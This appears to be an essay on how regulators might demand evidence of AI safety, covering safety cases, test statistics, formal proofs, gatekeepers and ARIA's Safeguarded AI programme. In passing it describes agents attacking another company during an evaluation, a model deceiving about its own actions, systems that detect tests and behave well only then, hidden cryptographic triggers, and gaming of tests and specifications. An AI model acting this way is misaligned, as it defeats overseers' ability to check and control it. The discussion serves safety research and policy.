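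| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 1–2: improvised, then standard tests; 3–5: automated searches for failures; 6–7: searches that would cover every input if they ran forever; 8: searches that also show how much remains uncovered; 9: a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for humans to read and check |

They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. State-of-the-art automated evaluations are at level 3.

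A high level on one scale doesn't make up for a low level on another. If the specification is a rule in English that a black-box AI interprets, even a level 10 proof is only as good as that AI's interpretation. A regulator would therefore have to set a minimum for each component. Requiring the highest level everywhere would be a mistake, because nobody knows how to write down everything that humans want. But engineers routinely write level 3 specifications for machines such as drones. Different parts of one system can also meet different levels. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling sensors very strictly and people more loosely. The world model could list many ways a person might behave without predicting which will happen, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe in all of them.

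Even a perfect proof gives only a probability of safety if the world model might be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a system proven safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. Over a million steps, this bound is 99.9% if *ε* is one in a billion, but only 37% if *ε* is one in a million. The proof cannot supply *ε*, so somebody has to estimate it from evidence about the world.

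A proof's great advantage is that people who distrust each other can all accept it, once they agree on the specification and the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, which countries ratified partly because each could verify that the others were not diverting material to weapons.

A developer can cheat by proving something easy. A company might prove that its AI can never open a network connection and call the AI safe, even though the AI could persuade an employee to open one. An honest developer can also prove the wrong thing by using a measurable proxy for harm. A capable AI may then find a plan that satisfies the proxy but still does harm. So a regulator who demands proof should not let the developer choose what to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally decide collectively which risks are acceptable.

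### A number and a reason to believe it

Aguirre asks for something a little weaker in Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He defines a guarantee as a probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe that number. He would require one for any AI that acts autonomously, much as other safety-critical industries publish the mean time between failures. The ideal is zero failures, and he hopes formal proofs can get close to that for properties such as a human's ability to shut the system down.

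His definition needs both the number and the reason, because a regulator can't judge whether the risk is small enough without a number, and a number without a reason is a guess. The regulator could set stricter limits for greater harms. For example, it might tolerate one accident a year that kills one person, but only one every million years that kills a thousand.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, compared this standard to drug licensing in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. He said that AGI without "quantitative safety bounds" should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without figures for how many people will suffer side effects. His proposed rule would require only numerical bounds, but in his research he aims for systems for which the laws of physics make the harm impossible.

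The comparison with drugs supports making the developer produce the evidence, but it is a poor argument for demanding proof, because drug trials provide statistical evidence. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one patient in a thousand will. This is often good enough for a drug, because doctors can withdraw it if a rarer effect appears later. People might not be able to withdraw an AI that escapes human control. Unlike a drug, an AI might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

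Bridges are perhaps a better precedent. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Engineers used that theory to calculate what a bridge would bear before anyone crossed it, without proving that no bridge could fall. AI developers have no comparable theory.

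Bad assumptions can easily produce an impressive safety figure. Suppose a company runs two monitors, each of which misses one dangerous action in a thousand. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same action only once in a million. But if the company built both monitors from the same model, they may miss the same actions, and the true figure could be as bad as one in a thousand. A regulator who accepts such figures therefore needs staff who can challenge the assumptions behind them.

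### A safety case

Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to justify deploying a system, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training. This matters because a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026.

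A safety case for a training run might claim that the model cannot harm anyone outside the company. The developer would split this into smaller claims and give evidence for each. Two of these might be that the model has no internet access and that staff would stop the run in time if it got out. After the July attack, OpenAI set a goal of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A reviewer could then ask how much damage the model might do in that hour.

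In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, though OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". It doubted that AI developers could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

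Bu Shuqing describes OpenAI's procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The safety case has to cover alignment training, the containment of the model and live monitoring. A member of another team then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Any of the senior reviewers, who include the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If staff discover a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, they must begin pausing every run it affects. By 18 November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before advancing to the next stage of development or deployment.

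This is much more demanding than publishing test scores at launch. Mowshowitz was unsure that it would be enough, but wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that implementing it fully would put the industry "miles ahead of where we are today". The dissenting report is the best part, because someone who wants to start a training run tends to find reasons to believe it is safe.

The procedure's main weakness is that the reviewers with a veto work for the company whose plans they review. Even a safety case that documents every precaution can fail if its reviewers are not free to reject it. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two employees told top executives, months before OpenAI's agents went rogue, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives ignored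 them to meet release deadlines. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule.

Outside reviewers would help, but they would have to rely on judgement, because safety cases have no equivalent of a proof checker. *Safety Cases*, written by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that safety cases can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but says that questions about the method remain open. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. It could make their standards more consistent, but it would not be fully independent if the companies controlled it.

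### Passing tests

Under the weakest standard, a system passes if it fails rarely enough when its developer runs it through a set of tasks, often with people or other AIs trying to make it misbehave. Tests are popular because they are relatively cheap and anyone can compare the scores. They are also good at showing that a system is *unsafe*. The internal tests that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done.

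Showing that a system is safe is much harder. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each run, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below one in a million, testers need enough runs that a system with a failure rate of exactly one in a million would have only a 5% chance of passing by luck:

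e^(−*n*/1,000,000) = 0.05, so *n* = 1,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 3,000,000.

They therefore need about three million runs without a failure, or about 4.7 million if the test allows one failure. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. The confidence is only 63%, because a car with exactly that failure rate would complete a million miles without an intervention 37% of the time.

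One failure in a million may also be far too many. A system that people use a billion times a year could fail a thousand times in that year. If a failure would be catastrophic, a regulator might want the yearly chance of one to be no more than 1%, which at the same level of use means no more than one failure in 100 billion runs. Testers would need about 300 billion runs, or 300 years of normal use, to show this.

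More computing power could speed up the tests, but it would not justify the assumption that the test runs are a random sample of the system's runs in use. Conditions change after release, and users try things that testers did not. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of release.

The assumption fails completely for a system that recognises tests and behaves well only during them. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is deceptive in this way. An honest system would pass all three million runs, but so would a deceptive one that recognised every test. The inspector should therefore still put the chance of deception at 10% after the system passes.

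Testing on this scale can catch a careless deceiver. A system that mistook one test in a million for real use, and misbehaved whenever it did, would have a 95% chance of being caught within three million runs. A more careful system would misbehave only after a signal that the testers could not fake. Similarly, a saboteur can use cryptography to give a model a hidden trigger that is extremely hard for anyone else to find. Looking inside the model might reveal either problem, but more tests of the same kind probably would not.

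Developers can also game tests by training a model on the questions or by submitting new versions until one passes. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing, a developer who submits 20 independently trained versions has a 64% chance that at least one passes. A regulator who relies on tests should keep them secret and count every attempt.

### Wanting a halt without asking for proof

Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop building superintelligence, but they don't call for the strongest standard, a proof of safety. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they say that demanding a proof probably wouldn't be worth it even if someone could provide one, and that society should take justified risks. They quote Albert Einstein's remark that the laws of mathematics are not certain insofar as they refer to reality. They compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, where the passengers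 don't need to argue about whether the seatbelts are good enough before telling the driver to stop.

Demanding proof also has a tactical drawback, because opponents can point out that nobody proves cars or medicines safe either. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence would fail any reasonable standard given current knowledge, people can agree to stop now without agreeing on a standard, though they would still need one to decide when to start again.

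Yampolskiy is stricter. In an essay for the magazine Nautilus, the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt and Yampolskiy argue that "only probabilistic confidence" in the control of superintelligence is unacceptable when the stakes are so high. But they also say that people can have only probabilistic confidence in mathematicians' proofs, so by their own account nothing could meet their standard. They nearly accept this, since they think controlling a self-improving AI is impossible, but then they are asking for a ban rather than a standard of safety.

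A numerical limit avoids this problem because it allows for some remaining risk. However, someone must then say how large a chance of human extinction is acceptable, which is uncomfortable to write into law. A regulator who approves a system without naming a figure has still accepted some risk, but nobody can tell how much.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Under any of these standards, the evidence will be inconclusive in some cases, and what happens then depends on who bears the burden of proof. If critics bear it, the developer may go ahead until they show that the system is dangerous, whereas a developer who bears it has to wait.

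If a regulator thinks a disaster would be 999 times as bad as a success would be good, allowing the system is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 0.1%. If critics instead had to show that disaster was more likely than not, the developer could go ahead with any risk up to 50%. For a system whose risk appears to be between 0.1% and 50%, the burden of proof matters more than the choice between a safety case and a numerical limit.

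Hunt and Yampolskiy put the burden of proof on companies, citing the precautionary principle. They take it to require positive proof of safety before anyone uses a new technology in the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues agree, but only above some threshold of risk or capability, so the developer of a spelling checker would not have to prove anything. Putting the burden on developers is also practical, because they have the models, the records of past failures and the staff who understand them, while outside critics often cannot run the experiments.

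The main objection is that waiting also does harm. If nobody could meet the burden of proof, people would never get any medical advances that only a more capable AI could bring. Aguirre concedes that slower cures would be a real loss, but argues that almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits if people wait until AI is safe, whereas a disaster might be irreversible. His argument is strong if the wait is a few decades and less capable AI can provide most of the benefits in the meantime, as he expects, but it is weaker for those who would die during the wait.

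OpenAI now accepts the burden in principle. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by its head of global affairs (Lehane 2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It would set the thresholds partly by "perplexity", a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

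Perplexity can indicate when a developer should give the public some evidence, but it doesn't measure safety, because a model that predicts text extremely well may still be deceptive. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a similar proposal eight days earlier. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he did not specify what safety milestone developers would have to reach, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

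## Producing a safety proof and having it checked

To prove that a system is safe, a developer must first model the system and its surroundings and write a specification. The developer then searches for a proof and gives it to a proof checker, and the system may run only if the proof passes. Engineers have verified small programs this way for decades, but they rarely used the method for anything large because finding the proofs took so much skilled labour. By late 2026, AI could do much of that work.

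### A small example in full

Suppose a controller keeps a cold store close to its target temperature. Let *x* be the deviation from the target in degrees. Each minute the controller halves the deviation, but open doors and warm deliveries then change it by some amount *d*. The developer's model is

*x*(next) = *x*/2 + *d*, where |*d*| ≤ 1.

The specification is that the deviation never exceeds 10 degrees either way, provided that it starts within that range.

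The proof works by induction, like the one for the lift doors. The developer needs an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Here the safe range itself will do:

1. Assume that |*x*| ≤ 10 now.
2. Then |*x*/2| ≤ 5.
3. According to the model, |*d*| ≤ 1.
4. The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, so |*x*/2 + *d*| ≤ 5 + 1 = 6.
5. Since 6 ≤ 10, the next deviation is also within the safe range.
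6. By induction, so is every later one, and the store stays safe for ever.

A proof checker can confirm every line without any information about refrigeration.

If disturbances can reach 6, line 4 gives 5 + 6 = 11. Line 5 then requires 11 to be at most 10, so the checker rejects the proof. In this case the store really is unsafe, because if it starts exactly on target, three disturbances of 6 in a row take the deviation to 6, then 9, then 10.5.

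More generally, suppose the controller multiplies the deviation by *a*, disturbances can reach *D* and the safe limit is *R*. The proof works exactly when

*aR* + *D* ≤ *R*.

With *a* = 1/2 and *R* = 10, the store can tolerate disturbances of up to 5. To handle disturbances of 6, the developer could fit better doors, install a stronger cooler that leaves only 40% of the deviation, or show that the goods can tolerate a deviation of 12 degrees. Developers can therefore often learn what to change from a failed proof.

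However, a proof can fail even when the system is safe. If the developer had tried |*x*| ≤ 1 as the invariant, the checker would have rejected it, because a deviation of 1 can grow to 1.5. Finding a better invariant for this store takes only a minute, but for a large program the search can take years, possibly without anyone knowing in advance whether it will succeed.

The proof above is about a formula, but the store runs a program, so the developer must also prove that the program calculates *x*/2 accurately enough. If rounding adds an error of at most 0.01, the bound rises from 6 to 6.01 and the proof still works.

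### Putting an AI behind a gatekeeper

The store's owner may want an AI to control the cooling, because it could save money by cooling more when electricity is cheap. Nobody knows how to prove much about what a large neural network will do. But the developer can prove that the store is safe without proving anything about the AI.

Each minute the AI proposes a setting, and a gatekeeper calculates the deviation *p* that this setting would produce before any disturbance. If |*p*| ≤ 9, the gatekeeper allows the setting. Otherwise the halving controller takes over for that minute and reduces the deviation to at most 5. Disturbances add at most 1, so the deviation stays within 10 whatever the AI proposes.

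If disturbances could reach 6, the gatekeeper could allow only |*p*| ≤ 4. Even the fallback would then fail, because halving a deviation of 10 leaves 5. A gatekeeper needs a safe action that is always available, and designing that action may be harder than checking the AI's proposals.

Nora Ammann directs a research programme on this kind of system at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes certifying a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller as one system. This arrangement suits an AI that can only change a cooling setting. If the AI could also email the owner, the gatekeeper would need a rule for blocking harmful emails, and nobody has a formal definition of what makes an email harmful.

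### Tegmark and Omohundro's design

In 2023 Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed using proofs to control AGI. They argued that AI would soon make this technically feasible and that no other method could guarantee control.

Their design starts from *proof-carrying code*, which the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, for example that a visiting program may read only certain parts of memory. Whoever supplies the program attaches a proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's computer works out from the program what the proof must establish and checks that it does, so the owner doesn't have to trust the supplier. If somebody alters the program in transit, the proof will usually fail the check, and if it passes, the altered program also obeys the policy.

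Proof checking protects only computers that require a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want hardware that runs only code with a valid proof. A data centre built from such chips could not run an unproven program even if its owner wanted to. The chips would have to resist tampering, or the owner could switch off the check. They would not prevent a rival data centre from running unproven programs on ordinary chips.

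Proof-carrying code is hard to apply to a neural network because the network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that no programmer chose. Tegmark and Omohundro want developers to extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Developers would use the network to discover the algorithm, but deploy only the verified program. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compares this to asking a colleague who has invented an algorithm for flying a rocket to write it down, instead of putting the colleague at the controls.

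Researchers have managed the extraction for very small networks. In 2024 Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues trained networks on 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers, and automatically turned the networks for 32 of those tasks into Python programs. It is unclear how well this would work for larger networks and harder tasks. Programmers tried for decades to write rules for recognising a face or translating a novel, and neural networks did far better.

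Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can turn into code. Cats cannot write down any of what they know, and humans can write down only a modest fraction. If he is right, stronger AI would be easier to replace with verified code. But even a superintelligence might be unable to express some of its skills in a program short enough to verify, or people might be unable to specify what the program should do. Developers would then have a strong commercial reason to deploy the network itself, and the design depends on people not doing so.

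### What engineers have verified by hand

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its 8,700 lines of C code met their specification, assuming that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code worked correctly. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof work uncovered another 144.

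Writing the kernel took about 2 person-years. The proof took about 20 and ran to about 200,000 lines, although about 9 of those person-years went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. This ratio fits the experience of Leonardo de Moura, who created the programming language Lean in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, he says that proving software free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as building it, so it was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography.

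DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested verified software against real attackers in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Ammann notes that verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attack by professional hackers on real systems, including a helicopter. In one test the hackers started with control of the helicopter's camera software and still could not get into its flight controls. The engineers had verified only the parts that keep a compromised program away from the rest of the system. A developer would want to isolate a misbehaving AI in the same way.

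Safety proofs are hard to scale to large systems. At a rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, not counting the reusable tools, 10 million lines would need about 12,600 person-years. Ammann says that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, so the true figure would probably be higher.

Neural networks are even harder to verify. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified networks from a prototype system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. For one network, they proved that it always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. Each network had 300 units, and each unit is either on or off for a given input. For any one pattern of on and off units, the network reduces to a simple linear formula, but 300 units allow 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. The researchers' method could rule out huge numbers of patterns at once,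 yet some of the proofs took many hours.

Those networks had about 13,000 weights each. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion, about 13 million times as many. Also, no rule like "turn right when an aircraft approaches from the left" would cover most of the ways GPT-3 could do harm.

In a newer method, the developer looks for a *certificate*, a mathematical function whose existence implies that the system is safe or stable, instead of analysing the whole controller directly. In the cold store, the size of the deviation, |*x*|, is such a function. Whenever |*x*| is above 2, the next deviation is at most |*x*|/2 + 1, which is smaller than |*x*|, so the store always moves back towards its target until it is within about 2 degrees. Nobody could write the function for a power grid by hand, but Ammann suggests training a second neural network to supply it. The checker then only has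 to confirm that the function has the right properties. If the second network has learned badly, the check fails and the developer tries again.

### Getting AI to write the proofs

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, 2025) measured how well language models could do "vericoding". In vericoding, a person writes only a formal specification, and an AI does the laborious part, writing both the program and a proof that the program meets it. In one task, the model had to write a program that adds two binary numbers. The specification required the output to be a valid string of ones and zeros whose value equals the sum of the inputs.

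The benchmark, published in September 2025, contains 12,504 specifications. The researchers took some from existing tests for programs and proofs, and used AI to translate others from ordinary descriptions or between languages. Their main comparison excluded specifications that failed quality checks and one large group that they reported separately. Each of nine models usually had five attempts at a task. After a failed attempt, the model received the checker's error messages and could correct its answer.

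| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models | Same, for arithmetic on very large numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% | 48% |
| Rust, with the verification tool Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% | 5% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% | 13% |

The models do best in Dafny partly because it passes much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, whereas a Lean proof has to spell out more of the steps. Rust programs also have to deal with the limits of real machines, such as numbers too large for the memory set aside for them. Bursuc and colleagues think the models scored badly in Lean mainly because they had learned it from mathematics rather than from programs.

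Repeated attempts make a pass on an ordinary safety test less reliable, but they don't have this effect on a proof. If the checker and the specification are sound, a wrong proof fails every time, so it is reasonable to count a task as solved when any of the nine models succeeds.

But a persistent search will also find loopholes. A model can insert a command to assume something false, from which anything can be proved, or rewrite the specification so that every program satisfies it. Bursuc and colleagues blocked both tricks. They also inspected a random sample of the successful answers by hand, and found that roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations. The proofs were valid, but about a quarter of the "verified" programs in the sample had met the wrong requirement. This is a warning to regulators, because it happened even though nobody was trying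 to deceive anyone.

The same researchers also tested the easier task of completing a proof for a program that already exists. They report that success rose from 68% to 96% in just over a year, but the first figure is for one model and the second is for several models together. The best single model reached 89%, which is still a large improvement.

All these scores come from models available by September 2025, and most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. Researchers have since tried larger projects. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the vericoding benchmark alongside Dalek Bench, in which a model must complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing codebase. In November 2025 Tegmark said his team was verifying the messaging app Signal.

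Early in 2026, a general-purpose AI with no special training in proofs translated zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean and proved it correct. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, told an audience in March that nobody had expected this to be possible yet. In another talk in May, De Moura showed the exact theorem, which is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gibibyte, at any compression level, returns the original.

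The theorem covers far more cases than anyone could test, but it does not require the compressed file to be smaller than the original, so a program that only copied its input would also satisfy it. The AI's program also passed zlib's ordinary tests, which would catch a program that only copied. Because tests can catch faults that a theorem allows, there is good reason to keep testing software after proving something about it. The theorem also does not cover what happens when an attacker supplies a corrupt file to decompress.

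### The Riemann hypothesis

AI has also written much longer proofs in pure mathematics. In September 2026, dozens of Claude agents produced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Anthropic says Claude worked largely autonomously. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in 1995, so Claude was putting known mathematics into a form a computer could check. That work used to take years. Thomas Hales announced a project to check his proof about the densest way to stack spheres in January 2003 and finished it in August 2014, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts.

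The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. It still had no known proof in August 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude had found a related result but could not settle the hypothesis itself. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof he had developed with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean.

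The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is the main shared library of mathematics written in Lean. The statement answers four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published a week earlier for any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean:

1. *Is the statement the right one?* Alpöge used Mathlib's own definition of the hypothesis, which experts had already examined.
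2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. *Does the code prove that statement?* Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem that Alpöge had proved.
4. *Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean?* Several independently written checkers accepted it.

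A regulator could ask the same questions about a safety certificate.

The checking took surprisingly little time. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one checker accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes, each on a large computer. He ran these checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude had also written most of the proof, which would be worrying if nobody else had checked it, but others could repeat the work with the files he published.

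Checkers can have faults too. Tegmark says that 300 lines of Python are enough to check a proof, but a checker that must handle modern mathematics quickly is more complicated. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that the number of bugs found in Lean's checkers spiked in 2026 because AI had become very good at finding them. Some people feared that an AI might exploit such a bug when it could not find a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an AI do this without being told to.

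Breitner responded by writing a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement, assuming ordinary set theory is sound. Somebody has to check that proof too, so some trust is still needed. But several separate programs would now have to be faulty for a false theorem to get through. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the same reason for having versions of Lean's checker in different programming languages.

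As another precaution, the volunteers checked a copy of the proof that contained only data and no code to run. Compiling the original means running some of its author's code, which could in principle attack the computer checking the proof. A gatekeeper that receives certificates from a powerful AI would need the same protection.

Nobody yet understands the whole proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge admits he released it before mastering much of the mathematics around it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematician James Maynard said something similar about everyone else. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, had not decided by early December whether to pay, and its president said the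 rules were written before AI.

This is good evidence for one part of the case for provably safe AI. A machine can produce an argument that no human understands, and people can still confirm within a day that it is valid without trusting the machine. Critics now have much less reason than they did before 2026 to doubt that AI will ever write proofs long enough for complicated systems.

However, a proof about prime numbers doesn't show whether Claude is safe. Mathematicians could state the Riemann hypothesis in one line and had agreed on its meaning for more than a century. A safety proof for a general-purpose AI would still need a specification and a world model, which Claude's proof does not provide.

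Even in mathematics, it can be hard to specify what should be proved. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, and wrote it out fully in Lean. Independent checkers accepted the proof, but Superinteressante reports that mathematicians are still debating whether it answers the original question. If experts can disagree about what a famous mathematical problem requires, a regulator should expect harder arguments about what counts as a safe AI.

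### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The most ambitious public attempt to build the whole procedure is Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million from ARIA. David Dalrymple, lead author of the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, designed it. Its first plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act in the world only through gatekeepers.

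Under the plan, one group of researchers would write tools for modelling systems and checking proofs, another would train AI to use these tools, and a third would apply the results to tasks such as balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials. If a grid operator saved a lot of money by using a powerful AI through a gatekeeper, governments would find it easier to require gatekeepers elsewhere.

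In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple cancelled the main phase of the second part. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary commercial models would soon do much of what he had planned to pay specialists to develop, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work, about 30% of the programme's budget, to the tools.

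ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of work on physical systems such as power grids, and turned to cybersecurity. The third part of the programme was meant to demonstrate a much safer way of releasing AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that this plan assumed developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, and that rapid progress proved the assumption false. Once anybody can use a powerful model directly, a gatekeeper in one power station does little to contain it, so ARIA now wants to make such facilities harder to attack.

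Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, gives two reasons for the changes in the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. AI had progressed faster than expected, which is why the £18 million went to the tools. A timely international consensus on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

These reasons affect the case for refusing unproven AI differently. Faster progress makes proofs easier to produce but leaves less time to use them. The loss of hope for a consensus is more serious, because the last step of the procedure, running only what passes, requires someone who can stop everything else from running. Better tools can make a gatekeeper easier to build, but people can still refuse to install it.

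The new aim is narrower and more achievable. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He pointed to HACMS as evidence that verification can make software meaningfully more secure. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. By November 2026 ARIA was giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

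Outside experts also see a use for narrow proofs. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and research what would do most to secure AI systems. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance. Their example is proving that an AI cannot send data out of its system without permission.

ARIA's tools are designed for AI to use. Fleets of AI agents would write the models and proofs, while people examined the specifications and assumptions. Ammann says that nobody should have to trust these agents blindly, but she lists as an open question how much they can help if they are poorly aligned or unreliable. A checker will reject a false proof from a dishonest agent, but it won't detect a gap that the agent finds convenient in a specification it drafted. People would have to find such gaps, and a small team may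 have thousands of pages of specifications to read.

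## Where a proof of safety falls short

A system with a valid safety proof can still be dangerous, because the proof is about a model of the world and the model may be wrong. Better science could ease this practical limit. There is also a logical limit that no progress will remove, which is that no checker can correctly judge every program. People often confuse the two limits, but they lead to different mistakes and need different replies.

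### Dickson's case against proofs about the physical world

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification would not provide strong guarantees against the main threats from AI in the near term. Proofs work on symbols, so they suit software, but physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules.

Dickson gave the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that internal bugs would not make the onboard software fail. They did not prove that the rover would land, or even that a short circuit would not stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cited attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

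Safety is much harder to prove in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested that machines for making DNA should require a proof of safety. Dickson replied that to prove a new virus harmless, someone would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. When researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1,400 terabytes, so a whole brain at the same resolution would take about 1.4 billion terabytes.

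Some harms are hard even to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context, so a rule against false statements would not cover it. A chatbot's developer also cannot know whether a reply will end up in a private email or a political speech.

Dickson accepted that AI would help to find proofs, as it since has, but he saw little sign that it would soon supply the models and specifications. He argued that a human-level AI would only add expert labour to problems that experts had already worked on for millions of hours. A superintelligence might solve them, but by then the proof would be too late.

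He also pointed out that a proof applies to a machine as described. A buyer cannot easily tell whether the physical machine has a hidden backdoor, or whether an online chatbot is the one somebody verified. Inspectors would have to keep examining the hardware.

### Omohundro's reply

Omohundro agreed that nobody can yet calculate whether an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmful, but he denied that the proof has to show this. A machine could be designed to make only sequences that a governing body had approved and signed with a cryptographic key, and to erase its own keys if anyone tampered with it. The proof would then have to show that the machine never makes an unsigned sequence, which requires a model of digital signatures and tamper sensors but not of biology.

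He added that a proof does not require a simulation. For example, a weight on a frictionless spring keeps the same total energy, so one line of algebra proves that it can never swing further than that energy allows.

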